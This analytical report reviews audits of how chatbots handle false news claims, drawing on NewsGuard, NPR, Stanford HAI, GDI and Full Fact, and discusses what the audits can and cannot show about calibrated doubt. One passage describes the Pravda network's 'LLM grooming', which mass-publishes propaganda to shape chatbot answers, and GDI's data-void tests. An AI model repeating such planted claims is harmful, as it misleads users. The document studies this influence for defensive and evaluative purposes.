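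### NewsGuard's audits of chatbots

A chatbot combines a model with a search tool, instructions and safeguards, so an audit of a chatbot tests them all together. The longest series of these audits comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories. It tests about ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. NewsGuard puts each claim in a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025).

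NewsGuard also chooses the claims. As Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains, they come from its own database of provably false ones. The rates below come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026):

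| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | not given | not given |

(The debunking rates for August 2024 and August 2025 are what remains after the other two.)

NewsGuard reported that the rate of false information from chatbots nearly doubled in the year to August 2025, from 18% to 35%. The share of successful debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. If it had stayed at 26%, answering every question would still have raised the overall rate from 18% to 26%, so answering more questions could account for almost half of the increase.

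NewsGuard links both changes to web search. Chatbots that once said they couldn't comment on a recent story because their training data ended too early now look it up, and sometimes find a propaganda site. The Decoder reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

The rates also depend on which claims NewsGuard picks. The June 2025 audit had 330 responses, which fits 11 chatbots, ten claims and three prompts. Each claim then accounts for a tenth of the responses, so one that every chatbot repeated in every response would add ten points to the rate. The repetition rate rose from 20% in July 2025 to 35% in August, a surprisingly large change for one month. Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. Claude's 10% in August 2025, for example, would be three answers out of 30.

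These audits are weak evidence about doubt for two further reasons. A chatbot that writes a fake news story on request may be following an instruction, regardless of how much credence it gives the story. And since every claim in them is false, the audits can't distinguish calibrated skepticism from blanket skepticism.

### A fairer comparison, and a harder one

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked a neutral and a leading question about each story and made no malicious requests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, a response had to begin with an accurate answer or challenge, analyse the claim or its sources correctly, and reach the right conclusion. NPR scored the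 responses against NewsGuard's fact checks.

They also tested ordinary search engines, counting one as failing only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search engines failed more often than the chatbots failed to challenge the stories. This comparison makes the chatbots look considerably better than NewsGuard's own headlines do, though, as Google objected, a user who asks about a foreign falsehood is already looking at an unusual topic.

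Some answers expressed the kind of doubt that researchers want. Asked how many people had signed an online petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Other answers expressed doubt too late to be much use. Meta AI treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a report by a French magazine, and did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

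OpenAI referred NPR to its published rules for model behaviour, which call for evidence from reliable sources. Meta said its protections range from filtering training data to safety training. These statements describe what the companies are trying to do, but don't show which of their measures produced a given answer.

An audit that includes true claims can measure more. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports in six regional services. Six chatbots with search answered them in February 2026, and the best got over 95% right. In a separate test, the researchers slipped one false detail into each question and recorded whether the chatbot noticed it and whether its final answer was correct:

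| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

GPT-5 answered only 19% correctly, though all four models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. Of the three models in the table, Grok detected the fewest false details but gave the most correct answers, because its search often found the right facts anyway. Good search can therefore produce a good score on this kind of audit even when the model shows relatively little doubt.

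Most errors on the ordinary questions also came from search. In 39% of these errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it answered from a different source on the same subject. When it found the right article, it almost always answered correctly. But the BBC's report served as the answer key, so a correct answer from another source could be marked wrong. One BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while an industry site gave 10% to 12%. The chatbot that answered 10% was marked wrong, although no one had shown that the BBC's figure was more accurate.

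### The Pravda network and data voids

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically publish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that they publish more than 3 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project thinks the sites exist mainly for machines because they are so hard for people to use. It calls the tactic of mass-producing and copying false stories to influence what language models say *LLM grooming*.

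Such stories could reach a chatbot through its training text or its searches. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, including cases where they failed to respond. The German broadcaster NDR found less direct influence in a test described in Volny's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, where chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries.

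Neither test can show whether Pravda articles in the training text changed what the models learned. A model's answer from memory comes without a citation, and the same stories usually circulate elsewhere. NDR found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels, including Russian state media channels, so a model could learn a story from one of those without being trained on the Pravda copy.

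The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories in English, French and German from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, 16.6% of the answers used the foundation's material in a way that could spread the propaganda, and 52% rejected the claims. Another 31% discussed the subject without saying that the information came from a sanctioned source. OpenAI replied that its model in the study was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

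The results are much worse when no reliable outlet has covered a story. The Global Disinformation Index, or GDI, asked two models with search about contested or false claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives 128 such answers for each model. Its percentages work out as follows:

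| Answer | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it with a warning or rebuttal | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it with a source but no judgement | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

GDI's main finding is that both models repeated about 70% of the claims, but they did so in very different ways. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry. It added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted this answer towards the 70%, although it is close to what a well-calibrated reader should say. Mistral's answers fell into all four categories when GDI asked it the same question eight times, so its doubt about this claim was unreliable.

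GDI also blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Without the block, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers. With the block, they appeared for only one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. Blocking known sites may do little if other sites carry the same story.

### When the rate of falsehood falls

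A chatbot can repeat fewer falsehoods without becoming better at judging them. After NPR showed Microsoft which questions its search summaries had answered incorrectly, the search engine no longer produced summaries for them. This removed the false answers, along with any correct answers to the same questions.

Better evidence on the web can also lower the rate. Shortly before the US elections of November 2026, a video that was probably altered with AI spread a false accusation against a Texas candidate. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard first tested them, but cited fact-checkers after the video had been widely debunked. This could have happened without any change to the models, which may have followed whatever their searches returned both times,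 as the models in the planted-claim experiments did.

A chatbot with calibrated skepticism would tell users that a single unverified video is weak evidence, even before anyone had published a correction. It would also accept equally surprising news that is well supported. Tests that use only false claims that have already been publicly debunked will miss much of this.

### Claims the models learned in training

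News audits mostly cover events after a model's training text ends, so they show little about what the model learned from that text. Questions about older claims test this more directly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted entrenched falsehoods. UA.News reports that leading chatbots rejected popular conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines, even when users kept insisting.

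These results are reassuring about famous myths, but many pages debunk those myths. A model could have learned the correction from its training text, just as it could have learned the myth. The results therefore don't show that it would doubt a falsehood that nobody has corrected.

The chatbots did worse on claims that had gone out of date. On 15 September, DeepSeek said Keir Starmer was still Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, a figure the government had replaced in June 2025. Full Fact's main complaint was that the chatbots stated old and current facts in the same confident tone. Some of these errors probably came from training text and others from old web pages, but the audit can't show which are which.

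In October 2026, researchers working for a democracy nonprofit found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Anthropic objected that some tests used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said their own comparison with the public website gave similar results.

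Retracted scientific papers would make a more precise test of doubt about training text, because the corpus contains both a finding and its later retraction. The experimenter would need to switch off search so that the chatbot couldn't look up the retraction notice, and include sound papers of similar age and fame as a control. Each finding would also need a separate check, because a journal can retract a paper for misconduct even when other studies support its conclusion.

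Comparisons between languages give the clearest sign that models absorb a controlled press. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom and attribute it to governments' control of the media. NewsGuard also found a difference between languages, with chatbots repeating false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

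A model that discounted state-controlled sources should give much the same account in both languages. But an answer can be favourable without being false, and chatbots with search may find different pages in each language. The comparison therefore gives some evidence that models' answers reflect the text available in a language, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training.
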